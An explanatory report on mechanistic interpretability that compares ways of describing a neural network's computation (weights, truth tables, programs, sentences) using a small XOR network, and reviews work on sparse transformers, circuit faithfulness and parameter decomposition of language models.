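# Which forms of description make a neural network's computation understandable to people

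## What a network computes and what it means to describe it

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by a long series of multiplications and additions. Engineers design the general structure of the calculation, but a training procedure sets most of the numbers in it, adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, and the largest have hundreds of billions of trained numbers. Anyone with the file can look up any of these numbers, but it is much harder to find out how the network gets from a question to an answer, because no engineer wrote those steps.

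Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what a network computes. Researchers in its mechanistic branch study the network's internals as well as its inputs and outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes their aim as a complete specification of the computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode (program steps written for people to read). Researchers also describe networks by their trained numbers, by the properties of the input that they seem to detect, by state machines and by ordinary sentences, and they disagree about which of these forms lets a person understand the computation.

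Which descriptions make a network's computation understandable depends on what "understand" means. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that a person understands how a network decides if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. By this definition, a clear-looking diagram provides no understanding if it doesn't help anyone predict the network's behaviour or repair it.

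### Weights, activations and layers

The smallest working part of a network is a unit, or neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. The textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* discusses three popular choices for that function. The simplest is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which replaces a negative total z with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged.

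Units that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer. *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a chapter of another textbook, defines a network as functions applied one after another, f(x) = fn(…f2(f1(x))), where each function is a layer that turns one list of numbers into another. The last layer gives the output, and the layers before it are called hidden layers.

A neural network has two kinds of numbers, parameters and activations. The parameters are the weights (including biases), which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers that the units produce while the network processes a particular input, so they vary with the input. Sharkey and colleagues describe the parameters as implementing an algorithm that transforms the activations step by step until it produces an output.

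Without the ReLU, or some other function with a bend or curve in it, extra layers would be pointless. University slides by Cinar and Gaussier (2017) explain that if each layer only took weighted sums, two layers in a row would multiply the input by one matrix and then by another, and a single matrix could do the same.

### One small network in five forms

The slides illustrate the point with a network from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, and it is small enough to describe completely. Two inputs, a and b, feed two hidden units:

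- h1 = max(0, a + b)
- h2 = max(0, a + b − 1)

The output is h1 − 2·h2. When both inputs are 0, both hidden units are 0 and so is the output. When one input is 1 and the other is 0, h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and the output is 1. When both inputs are 1, h1 is 2, h2 is 1 and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. So for inputs of 0 and 1, the network computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

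No purely linear network can compute XOR. If the output were a weighted sum of the inputs a and b plus a constant, the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) would have the same sum as the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1). For XOR, the sums must be 0 and 2. Ma (2025), in *Deep Learning Book 6.1*, gives a geometric version of this argument. The two inputs that should yield 1 sit at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two corners.

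Here is the network in five forms of description.

| Form | The network in this form | What a reader gets at a glance | What a reader cannot get, or only with work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Four input weights of 1; hidden biases 0 and −1; output weights 1 and −2; output bias 0 | What feeds what; that a and b count equally; which number to change | What the nine numbers accomplish together |
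| Truth table | (0,0) → 0; (0,1) → 1; (1,0) → 1; (1,1) → 0 | The output for each listed input | Any other input; anything about how the output comes about |
| Decision tree | Is a on? If yes: output 0 if b is on, otherwise 1. If no: output 1 if b is on, otherwise 0 | Why one particular case came out as it did | That a and b play the same part; whether the network checks anything in this order |
| Two-step program | Count the inputs that are on; output 1 if the count is 1, otherwise 0 | A quantity held between input and output; how to extend the rule to more inputs | Where the network holds the count, if it does |
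| Sentence | "Exactly one is on" | The rule, in words a person can remember and pass on | Every detail of the mechanism |

All five descriptions are correct for the four inputs they cover. If a = b = 0.25, the sum is 0.5, so h1 is 0.5, h2 is 0 and the network outputs 0.5. The program finds a count that is not 1 and returns 0. The truth table has no row for this input. The tree and the sentence don't specify whether 0.25 counts as "on"; if it does not, both lead to 0. Only the weights give the right answer, though the reader has to do the arithmetic to get it.

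The forms differ in other ways on other inputs. At a = b = 0.5 the network's output is 1. A program that "counts" by adding the inputs also returns 1, but one that counts how many inputs equal 1 returns 0, although the two programs agree whenever the inputs are zeros and ones. At a = b = 2 the output is 4 − 2·3 = −2, which a reader given the description "exactly one is on" would be unlikely to predict. As the sum of the inputs grows from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and as the sum grows further, the output falls at the same rate without limit. This behaviour is easy to state once it has been worked out, but none of the five forms shows it directly.

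### What a notation brings forward

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr defines a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does it. His example is the number thirty-seven, which can be written as 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary, or XXXVII in Roman numerals. The Arabic form shows the number as three tens and seven ones, while the binary form shows it as a sum of powers of two (32 + 4 + 1). Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but harder to tell whether it is a power of two, and binary does the reverse. Addition and multiplication are easy in both, but multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. Any representation makes some information explicit at the expense of other information, which is pushed into the background and "may be quite hard to recover".

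Some descriptions make information hard to extract, while others omit it entirely. The three numerals all stand for the same number, and any of them can be converted into any other with enough work. Some of the five forms above are interchangeable in this way, but others are not. For example, one can compute every row of the truth table from the weights, but one cannot recover the weights or the output at 0.25 from the truth table, because countless different networks have the same four rows. When someone objects that a description leaves something out, it helps to ask whether the missing information could be extracted with enough effort or cannot be recovered at all.

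Marr also distinguished three levels at which one can explain any information-processing device, and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register. The top level, which he called the computational theory, concerns what the device does and why. The register adds because addition is the only operation that meets shoppers' expectations of a bill, which are that buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same amount as paying for them together, and a refund cancels a purchase. The middle level concerns the representation and the algorithm, for instance Arabic digits added from the right with carrying. The bottom level is the physical realisation, such as gears or transistors. Different physical systems can run the same algorithm, so a child with a pencil may add the same way as the machine. Marr held that the levels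 constrain one another only loosely, with a wide choice at each, and that some phenomena can be explained at only one or two of them.

In the small network, the sentence and the truth table both belong to the top level, although the truth table shows only what the network computes, not why. The program and the tree are rival accounts of the middle level, and the weights belong to the bottom level. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) sorts claims about language models in the same way, using grammar as its example. The top-level claim is that a model can complete sentences grammatically. The claim about the algorithm is that the model first finds the subject, then determines whether it is singular or plural, and then picks the matching verb. The claim about implementation is that a certain set of neurons encodes the subject's number.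 According to the paper, most interpretability research up to 2024 had concentrated on implementation, some had begun on algorithms, and the top level remained relatively unexplored.

### The parts of a language model

The bottom level of a language model has more kinds of part than the small network, though one of them is nearly identical to it. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe what happens next as traffic on a shared channel, the residual stream. Every position in the text has its own list of numbers in the stream. Each layer reads the lists, computes something, and adds its result to them. After ℓ layers the stream therefore holds a plain sum:

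h_ℓ = h_0 + (what the attention modules of layers 1 to ℓ added) + (what the MLPs of layers 1 to ℓ added)

where h_0 is the starting list for each token. This is convenient for anyone who wants to take the computation apart, since one can ask what each part contributed to the total. It doesn't make the parts independent, because each of them computes its contribution from a stream to which earlier parts have already added theirs. The formula also omits a rescaling step called layer normalisation, which Barez and colleagues fold into the neighbouring weights as an approximation.

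Attention modules move information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. For every position, a head computes three short lists of numbers, the query, the key and the value. It multiplies one position's query with the keys of the others to get a score for each, then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The head blends the values in those proportions and writes the result to the position the query came from. In "the keys to the cabinet are", a head might use this process to get the information that the subject is plural from "keys".

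The MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each position separately. In the original transformer, an MLP computes W2·max(0, W1·h + b1) + b2, where h is the list at that position, W1 and W2 are tables of weights, and b1 and b2 are lists of biases. This has the same form as the earlier small network, but with thousands of hidden units instead of two. Many newer models use a different function instead of the ReLU. Barez and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that attention heads mostly route and combine information, while MLPs often transform it or supply facts.

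### Two measuring tools

Researchers most often check whether a description matches parts like these by ablation. They remove a part, usually by overwriting its activation with a fixed value, and see how the output changes. In the small network, setting h2 to zero leaves only h1, and the four outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 2. Only the last is wrong, which shows that h2 matters only when both inputs are on.

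The result depends on the replacement value. The average of h2 over the four inputs is 0.25, and replacing h2 with this average instead of zero gives outputs of −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, all of which are wrong. Both procedures are called ablation. Barez and colleagues distinguish two questions that ablation can address, necessity and sufficiency. A part is necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and a set of parts is sufficient if the behaviour persists when everything outside the set is overwritten. They also warn that when several pathways in a network do the same job, removing one may change little even though it contributed to the behaviour.

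To judge how much an output has changed one needs a measure of distance. The output of a language model is a probability for every token that could come next, and the usual measure for comparing two such lists is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

P is one list of probabilities, Q is the other, and the sum runs over all possible tokens x. The divergence is zero when the lists are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the intact model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and after an ablation it gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.5·log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Swapping the lists gives about 0.37, so the order matters. Researchers usually put the intact model first.

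The formula weights each token by its probability in P, so even a tenfold change in the probability of a rare output barely affects the divergence. For example, if the intact model gives a dangerous answer with a probability of one in a thousand, and the altered model gives it with a probability of one in a hundred, the divergence stays below 0.01. A low KL divergence is therefore good evidence that two models mostly behave alike, but they may still differ greatly in exceptional cases.

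### Four standards for a description

With these tools, we can say more precisely what makes one description better than another. Four standards matter, and the small network shows how they differ.

**Faithfulness** is the degree to which a description matches the network's outputs and inner workings. The two-step count-and-test program gets every output right on zeros and ones, but its second step has no counterpart in the network, which never tests whether anything equals 1. The network's computation is closer to "add the inputs, then take away two if both are on". An experiment can distinguish the two descriptions. When both inputs are on, h2 is 1. Copying that value into a run where only a is on changes the output to 1 − 2 = −1. The take-away description predicts this result, but the count-and-test program has nothing that corresponds to h2 and can only return 0 or 1. Researchers call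 this kind of copying an interchange intervention, and Barez and colleagues regard it, along with related tests, as stronger evidence for an explanation than observation alone.

**Range** is the set of inputs for which a description holds. The weights give the network's output for every pair of numbers, while the truth table gives it for only four pairs. Sharkey and colleagues ask for prediction "even on arbitrary inputs", which is the widest possible range. Researchers studying large models almost never achieve this. They test a description on a finite collection of texts and have to infer how well it holds for others.

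**Length** hardly matters with two inputs, but it soon does with more. For "exactly one is on" with twenty inputs, the truth table has 1,048,576 rows. A decision tree that reads the inputs in order, and stops as soon as it has found two that are on, has 211 end points. A network of the same design needs one more hidden unit, h3 = max(0, sum − 2), and 67 weights and biases in all. The program and the sentence are as short as before. This comparison favors the short forms because the function has a simple rule by construction, and we can't assume that a trained network has one.

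**Use** is what a reader can do with the description: predict an output, find the cause of an error, repair it, or notice that something is missing. It depends on the reader as well as the text, so only experiments with people can measure it. Barez and colleagues propose testing it directly by comparing how often people correctly predict a model's behaviour, or fix its errors, with and without an explanation. Their framework has five dimensions. Three of them (attribution faithfulness, completeness and causal validity) cover much of what this report calls faithfulness and range. The fourth is human interpretability, and the fifth is stability, which is whether a method gives the same result when repeated with a different random seed or a rephrased input. The framework leaves out length, although length determines whether anyone can read the description at all.

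The standards can conflict. The weights of a language model are perfectly faithful and cover every input, but they are far too long for anyone to read through. The description "exactly one is on" is short and useful, but wrong at 0.25. The same difficulty arises in larger models when researchers look for a circuit, a small part of a network's graph of computations that produces one behaviour. They seldom find one that is small, necessary and sufficient, and the survey estimates that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. Adding parts usually explains more but makes the circuit harder to understand.

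The conflict between faithfulness and use is the one most likely to go unnoticed. Barez and colleagues observe that interpretability papers often show how informative their results are to people but give less attention to whether the results match the network. This favors persuasive explanations. A reader who knew only the four rows of the truth table would find "exactly one is on" convincing and have no reason to try 0.25.

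## Reading the weights themselves

The main argument for describing a network by its weights is that the description is complete, because the weights contain everything the network learned in training. The list of weights is finite, and it gives the right output even where the other descriptions fail, as with the small network at 0.25. A reader also needs the formula that connects the weights, but engineers wrote that formula, and it takes only a few pages of code.

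Completeness matters most for rare behaviour. If a language model does something odd on one text in a billion, researchers who record its activations on a million texts will probably miss it, but the weights that produce the behaviour are still in the model's file.

The network also computes with the weights themselves, whereas many other descriptions use substitutes for them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* against methods that train a simpler function to imitate a layer and then explain that function instead. The substitute has a different form from the layer, so it is hard to trace an explanation back to particular weights and know which ones to edit to change the network's behaviour. The substitute may also fail to match the layer on a different kind of text, so people can't be sure that it will predict the network's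 behaviour there.

Nobody can read a list of billions of numbers, which is the usual objection to reading a network's weights directly. But even nine weights are hard to read, for reasons unrelated to the length of the list.

### Why raw weights are hard to read

A weight means little to a reader who doesn't know what it connects. The small network's output weight of −2 becomes informative once we know that h2 measures how far the sum of the inputs exceeds 1, and that the output should be 1 when exactly one input is on. In a language model, only the tokens going in and coming out have a known meaning. To find out what a neuron in the middle responds to, a reader has to look at its weights, which mostly connect it to other neurons whose meaning is also unknown.

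The individual numbers are also partly arbitrary. The three networks in this table give the same output for every pair of inputs.

| Version | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | max(0, a + b) | max(0, a + b − 1) | first − 2·second |
| Units reordered | max(0, a + b − 1) | max(0, a + b) | −2·first + second |
| Second unit rescaled | max(0, a + b) | max(0, 4a + 4b − 4) | first − 0.5·second |

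The order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary. A layer in even a small language model may have 3,072 of them, and the number of ways to order that many has more than 9,000 digits. The rescaling works because max(0, 4z) equals 4·max(0, z). The second unit's activation becomes four times as large, and dividing its output weight by four cancels the change. Any positive factor would work, so infinitely many lists of nine weights describe the same function. This can mislead someone who judges a unit's importance by the size of its output weight. The second unit has the larger output weight in the original network (2 against 1, ignoring the sign) but the smaller one in the rescaled network (0.5 against 1).

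Exact rescaling works with ReLU but fails with some of the smoother activation functions in newer models, while reordering works with any activation function. Attention heads can also be rescaled. Each head multiplies queries by keys, so doubling all its query weights and halving all its key weights leaves every attention score unchanged.

Some quantities don't change under these symmetries. The product of the weights along the path from a through the second unit to the output is 1·(−2) = −2 in the original and 4·(−0.5) = −2 after rescaling. In both versions, the unit starts to respond when the inputs add up to 1. These are the facts a reader wants, and each takes more than one weight to express. The symmetries therefore complicate reading the weights but don't prevent it, like having to agree on units before comparing measurements.

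Superposition is a harder problem. Researchers often describe networks in terms of features, which are properties of the input that a network seems to represent, such as "this word is a colour". In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons, with slight interference between them. A single neuron then responds to several unrelated things, and a weight between two such neurons takes part in many computations at once. Some weights may do nothing useful and exist only because features share neurons. Researchers have tried to address this by training networks with so few connections that features have little room to mix, and by dividing an ordinary network's weights into parts that each do less.

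### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and fell gradually, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

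A neuron with only a few connections can't collect a concept from many places or spread it over many others, so training favors keeping each concept in one place. In a separate note, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao argues that the main advantage of weight sparsity is the certainty that few interactions remain and that none of them is mere interference.

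To measure the benefit, Gao and colleagues built 20 small tasks in which a model chooses between two tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it. An algorithm learned which neurons and channels to keep (a channel is one position in one of the model's lists of numbers) and fixed the rest at their average activation over the training text. When sparse and dense models had the same loss (the average negative log-probability a model gives to the actual next token; lower is better), the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. When the researchers instead fixed only the parts inside a circuit at their averages, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

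The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. Nine connections are few enough for a person to read this circuit in the same way as the small XOR network.

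Reading the weights of a circuit for closing nested lists let researchers predict when the model would fail. The model has to output one closing bracket after a flat list and two after a nested one. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and another outputs the double bracket if the average is high enough. The model should therefore fail on long nested lists, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single open bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues lengthened the lists and found that the model did start to close nested lists with a single bracket. When they put unmatched open brackets in a comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with a double bracket. The failure on long lists occurred in the complete model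 as well as in the circuit, and even in ordinary dense models of similar ability. This counts as understanding under the definition that Sharkey and colleagues use, because knowing the mechanism let the researchers predict behaviour they had not yet seen.

The researchers interpreted only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day of work on each. The string circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and components the researchers left out of their explanation have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without already having the task in mind. Some of the parts also do other things on other texts.

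The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in both training and use, as dense models of similar ability. For a given total number of weights, making more of them zero gives smaller circuits but a higher loss. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has both smaller circuits and a lower loss, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

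They therefore hope to use sparse models to study dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with maps that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They changed the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" channel and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The same procedure worked less well on a task about colons and line breaks.

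### How far to trust a small circuit

A small circuit can be an artefact of the search for it. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two pronoun tasks, but most of the advantage disappeared on a third task, telling questions from statements. Drori then took a task in which the model had to follow a name with "he" or "she" and made it nonsensical by changing the right answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There is no reason for a model trained on stories to compute this, but the search still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, with about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the original task.

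Another of Drori's tests used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The two people had different genders in every sentence the search used, so a circuit could succeed by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. These rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. On such sentences the complete model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it can't have relied on the second name alone. Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points and kept the 77 circuits that did well on the original sentences. Many of these gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched. They were small, readable and accurate on the original sentences, but they described something the model doesn't do.

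These results are evidence against the search procedure, as Drori says, but they don't settle whether sparse training is worthwhile. Drori also set the removed parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Using averages may give more faithful circuits, but in Drori's models it led to circuits of about 100 nodes for the simple task of matching a pronoun to a name.

Someone who works on dividing up the weights of ordinary networks gave a likely explanation in a reply to Drori's post. In a large network, removing parts completely can produce almost any result, because the search can choose important parts whose removals cancel out. The commenter recommends removing random subsets of the supposedly unimportant parts, or those whose removal does the most damage.

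### Describing one weight at a time

Researchers can also study what each weight does across all the text a model sees, without searching for circuits. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) describes an automated test that uses a language model to write a short description of when a given weight matters, then checks that description on new text.

Researchers first set one weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most. The language model examines these places and writes up to 100 candidate descriptions as short programs, for example "the current token is *import* or *from*". Researchers then score a description in two ways. The recovery score measures how much of the lost performance returns when they restore the weight only where the description is true. The inverse score measures how much returns when they restore it only where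 the description is false. If the description is right, the recovery score should be close to 1 and the inverse score close to 0.

Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. With the weight restored only where the description is true, the loss is 0.0002 above normal, so the recovery score is 1 − 0.0002/0.0010 = 0.8. With the weight restored only where the description is false, the loss is 0.0009 above normal, so the inverse score is 0.1. Both scores pass, since the test requires a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25. The description must also be false for at least half of all tokens, because otherwise "any token at all" would get a perfect recovery score. With this limit, a description that picks tokens at random would get a recovery score of about 0.5 at best.

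The language model writes many descriptions and the researchers keep the best one, which may fit the original text by luck. They therefore test it on text that the language model did not see. According to the abstract, 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models pass this test, compared with 5–9% in two dense models. But a description can also fit one sample of new text by luck. When the researchers repeated the measurement on ten separate samples, 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted in the sparse models, but only 47% did in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. When they counted only the weights whose scores were reliably above those of an uninterpretable weight, a sizeable share of the sparse models' weights still passed, while the rates in the dense models fell to nearly zero.

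The stricter count strengthens the case for sparse training, because the gap between the two kinds of model widens as the test improves. But even in the sparse models, most of the nonzero weights fail. This may be partly because the descriptions can refer only to nearby tokens. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the description could mention only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also mention the eight tokens before it. A weight that matters whenever the text is about a person would fail the test even if its role were clear.

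A passing description states when a weight matters, but not what it contributes. A single neuron's weights still show more detail than its activation. One neuron in a sparse story model appears to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". Its input weights show that words like "said" and "shouted" raise its activation, while "thought", "believed", and certain commas and full stops lower it. The activation combines all of these influences into a single number.

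### Dividing the weights of an ordinary network

Nearly all language models in use are dense, so Bushnaq and colleagues developed adversarial parameter decomposition, a method for dividing up the weights of an existing network. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, called parameter components, and searches for a division in which the network needs only a few of them on any one input.

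Each part is a rank-one matrix, U·Vᵀ, where U and V are lists of numbers. Given an input x, it computes a weighted sum of the inputs, Vᵀx, then multiplies U by that number and passes on the result. The part therefore measures the sum defined by the weights in V, and the entries of U set how much of that sum each output receives. In the small XOR network, all four input weights are 1, so the input matrix is a single rank-one part with U = (1, 1) and V = (1, 1). It computes a + b and sends the result to both hidden units. This form makes it easy to see that the network uses only the sum of its inputs, which is hard to see in a list of four separate weights.

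Larger matrices need many parts, and there are countless ways to divide them. Bushnaq and colleagues narrow the choice with several requirements.

The parts must add up to the original weights, apart from a remainder Δ: W = Σ U_c·V_cᵀ + Δ. Training keeps Δ small, and the method treats it as something the network's computation should never require. A matrix may have more parts than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that share neurons.

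The network should need few parts on any one input. A second network, trained at the same time, predicts how much each part matters at each token. This number, called the part's causal importance, g, ranges from 0 to 1. Training penalises high values, so a part gets a high value only if the output depends on it.

It must be possible to remove the unneeded parts in any combination. The method multiplies each part by a number m between the part's importance, g, and 1, then runs the network with the altered weights, W′ = Σ m_c·U_c·V_cᵀ. A part with an importance of 1 stays unchanged, while a part with an importance of 0 may stay, shrink or disappear. For any values of m, the output should remain close to the original network's, as measured by KL divergence. There are too many combinations of values to try them all, so the method tries some at random and searches for the most harmful ones by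 repeatedly adjusting the values in the direction that increases the divergence. This search is the "adversary" in the method's name.

The combinations matter because parts can cancel each other out. Suppose the output depends on a weight of 1, and a bad division splits that weight into parts of 1, 3 and −3, which still add up to 1. Removing the 3 and the −3 together changes nothing, so a test that removes everything at once would count both as unnecessary. But removing only the −3 changes the weight to 4 and makes the output wrong. The stricter test therefore counts both as necessary, and the penalty on importance then pushes training to remove them. The reply to Drori warned about this kind of cancellation.

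Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example. Someone could invent a separate part for each text in the training data, build it to produce the right output on that text, and count it as important only there. With all the other parts removed, the output would match the network's exactly, even though the parts had nothing to do with how the network works. The stricter test can leave some of the other parts in, and these would interfere and make the output wrong.

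Finally, each part should be simple. Rank-one matrices are simple by construction, but one can still combine two unrelated jobs, such as one for positive values of Vᵀx and another for negative values. An extra penalty on parts that are very often important helps separate such jobs during training. The authors suspect that some mixtures remained, and do not claim that their penalty is the best one.

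The idea of dividing weights in this way dates from early 2025. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) explain in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that the original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), needed as much memory for each part as for the whole network. Researchers also had to guess in advance how many parts an input would use, and the method estimated each part's importance from gradients, which are often misleading. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) introduced the rank-one parts and the predicted importances, and it removed parts at random. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. In 2026, researchers added the adversary and divided a complete language model's layers for the first time.

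### Ten thousand parts of a small language model

That model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on the Pile, a large collection of texts. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, into parts, and left out the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers and back. The decomposition started with room for 38,912 parts and ended with about 10,000 that the model measurably uses. On an average token, the model needs 205 of them.

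Dividing the weights into parts makes them easier to read but doesn't make the whole list much shorter. Each part contains 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so 10,000 parts contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. A reader has less to read when studying a single input, because the 205 parts involved contain fewer than a million numbers.

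Many of the parts have recognisable roles. In the second layer, for instance, one part of the query matrix responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and one part of the key matrix responds to the word "it". Together they direct attention from the verb back to "it". Queries and keys affect the model only through their product, so it is more natural to interpret a pair of parts than a single weight in either matrix. Most parts also extend over several attention heads, so a description of this model that assigns one job to each head would divide the computation in the wrong places.

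The authors used a language model to compare the parts with those of other methods. They gave it several texts on which a part was active and one on which it was not, and it had to pick out the odd one. The parts did about as well as those of transcoders, which imitate an MLP with a wider layer in which few units are active at a time, provided that the authors ignored importances below 0.1. The number of parts in use also stayed at 6,500–7,000 when the authors allowed for eight times as many, whereas transcoders used nearly all the units available. This suggests that the number of parts reflects something about the network, and not just a setting of the method.

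The evidence on accuracy is less clear. When the researchers replaced all the MLPs at once, their method gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts, by all three ways they counted parts. But the comparison favoured their method, because they had trained its parts to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce the activations at each layer. When they trained both for the same goal, the lead disappeared. However, unlike the transcoders, their method also did reasonably well on goals they hadn't trained it for.

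The original model has a loss of 2.71. With all the parts in place but without Δ, the loss is 2.72. With only the parts that have an importance above zero, it rises to 2.94, a loss the original model had already reached after about 12% of its training. By this measure, the parts that the method identifies as important leave out much of what the model learned later.

The adversary's search gave more worrying results, showing that some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts are clearly essential to the model. After 20 steps of searching for the worst combination to remove, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. For comparison, changing an even choice between two tokens to 90% against 10% gives a divergence of 0.51. After 80 steps the divergence was 3.8, and after 320 steps it was 40.2, meaning that the tokens the original model expected had typically become about 10¹⁷ times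 less likely. The search had to use one way of removing parts for a whole batch of texts, so it could not exploit the peculiarities of a single sentence.

Bushnaq and colleagues accept that their division is less robust than they would like, but they argue that perfect robustness would be the wrong goal. Parts that a text doesn't need still produce a little noise, and a strong enough adversary can change the output by making the noise from many of them add up. They suggest requiring robustness only to removals that someone might want to perform, though they say they don't know how much robustness that is. Robustness matters because the method is mainly meant to combine explanations of single texts into an explanation of the whole model, which works only if the parts needed for one text don't disrupt the explanation of another.

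One example shows how much the choice of test affects the size of an explanation. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. A search that removed all the other parts together found a graph of 14 parts that predicted the bracket correctly. This graph failed completely when an adversary chose which other parts to leave in. A graph built with the adversary for a closely related prediction has 162 parts. Some of the 14 parts do matter, since removing two of them from the complete model lowers the bracket's probability to 0.046. But the smaller graph gives a very incomplete account of how the model arrives at its prediction.

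### Changing a weight by hand

People who understand a network's weights should be able to predict the effect of changing them. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a part of the third layer that is active on the opening character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on other colons. They kept V, which determines what the part detects, and replaced U, which determines its output, with a list of numbers that strongly favours the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

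For comparison, the researchers used a standard technique called LoRA to train small additions to the same weight matrix, aiming to produce the same behaviour while changing as little else as possible. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around the emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed the rest of the model's behaviour more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers say that they chose a task that suited their method and used the first way of editing they thought of. The experiment shows that a person can make a specific change by reading the weights, without collecting examples of the new behaviour.

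### What the parts leave unexplained

Bushnaq and colleagues draw graphs for particular texts that show how strongly each part of the model influenced the others. They acknowledge that these graphs do not explain the computation. A graph gives the strength of each influence on one text but not the rule that produces it, so nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph without going back to the model.

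For the input (1, 1), a graph of the XOR network would show that the sum of the inputs raises both hidden units, that h1 raises the output and that h2 lowers it. It wouldn't show that h2 stays at zero until the sum passes 1, which is why the network computes XOR. This depends on the bend in the ReLU, and dividing the weights into parts leaves out the bends. The authors have begun to study how parts interact at the neurons, and their early results suggest that the interactions may be simpler than they could have been. They want a short description of the computation, and they note that using few parts on each input is only a substitute for that.

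### Layers without bends

Another possibility is to build networks from bilinear layers, which have no separate activation function. Each hidden unit in a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them together. One such unit can compute the XOR of two binary inputs, a and b. If both sums are a − b, the unit's output is (a − b)², which is 0 when the inputs are equal and 1 when they differ.

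Multiplied out, this is a² − 2ab + b². Any output of a bilinear layer has the same general form, Σ B_ij·x_i·x_j, with one coefficient for each pair of inputs. (Constants can be included by adding an input that is always 1.) The coefficients are the same whatever the input values, whereas a ReLU unit uses a different formula on each side of its bend. Researchers can therefore analyse the layer from its weights alone. The table of coefficients also removes the symmetries described earlier, because it stays the same if we multiply one of a unit's sums by 4 and divide the other by 4, or reorder the hidden units.

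Standard linear algebra can then find the combinations of inputs that matter. The XOR unit's table of coefficients has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its eigenvectors, the directions that the table stretches without turning, are a − b, with a strength of 2, and a + b, with a strength of 0. So the output depends only on the difference between the inputs, and this holds for all numbers, not just 0 and 1.

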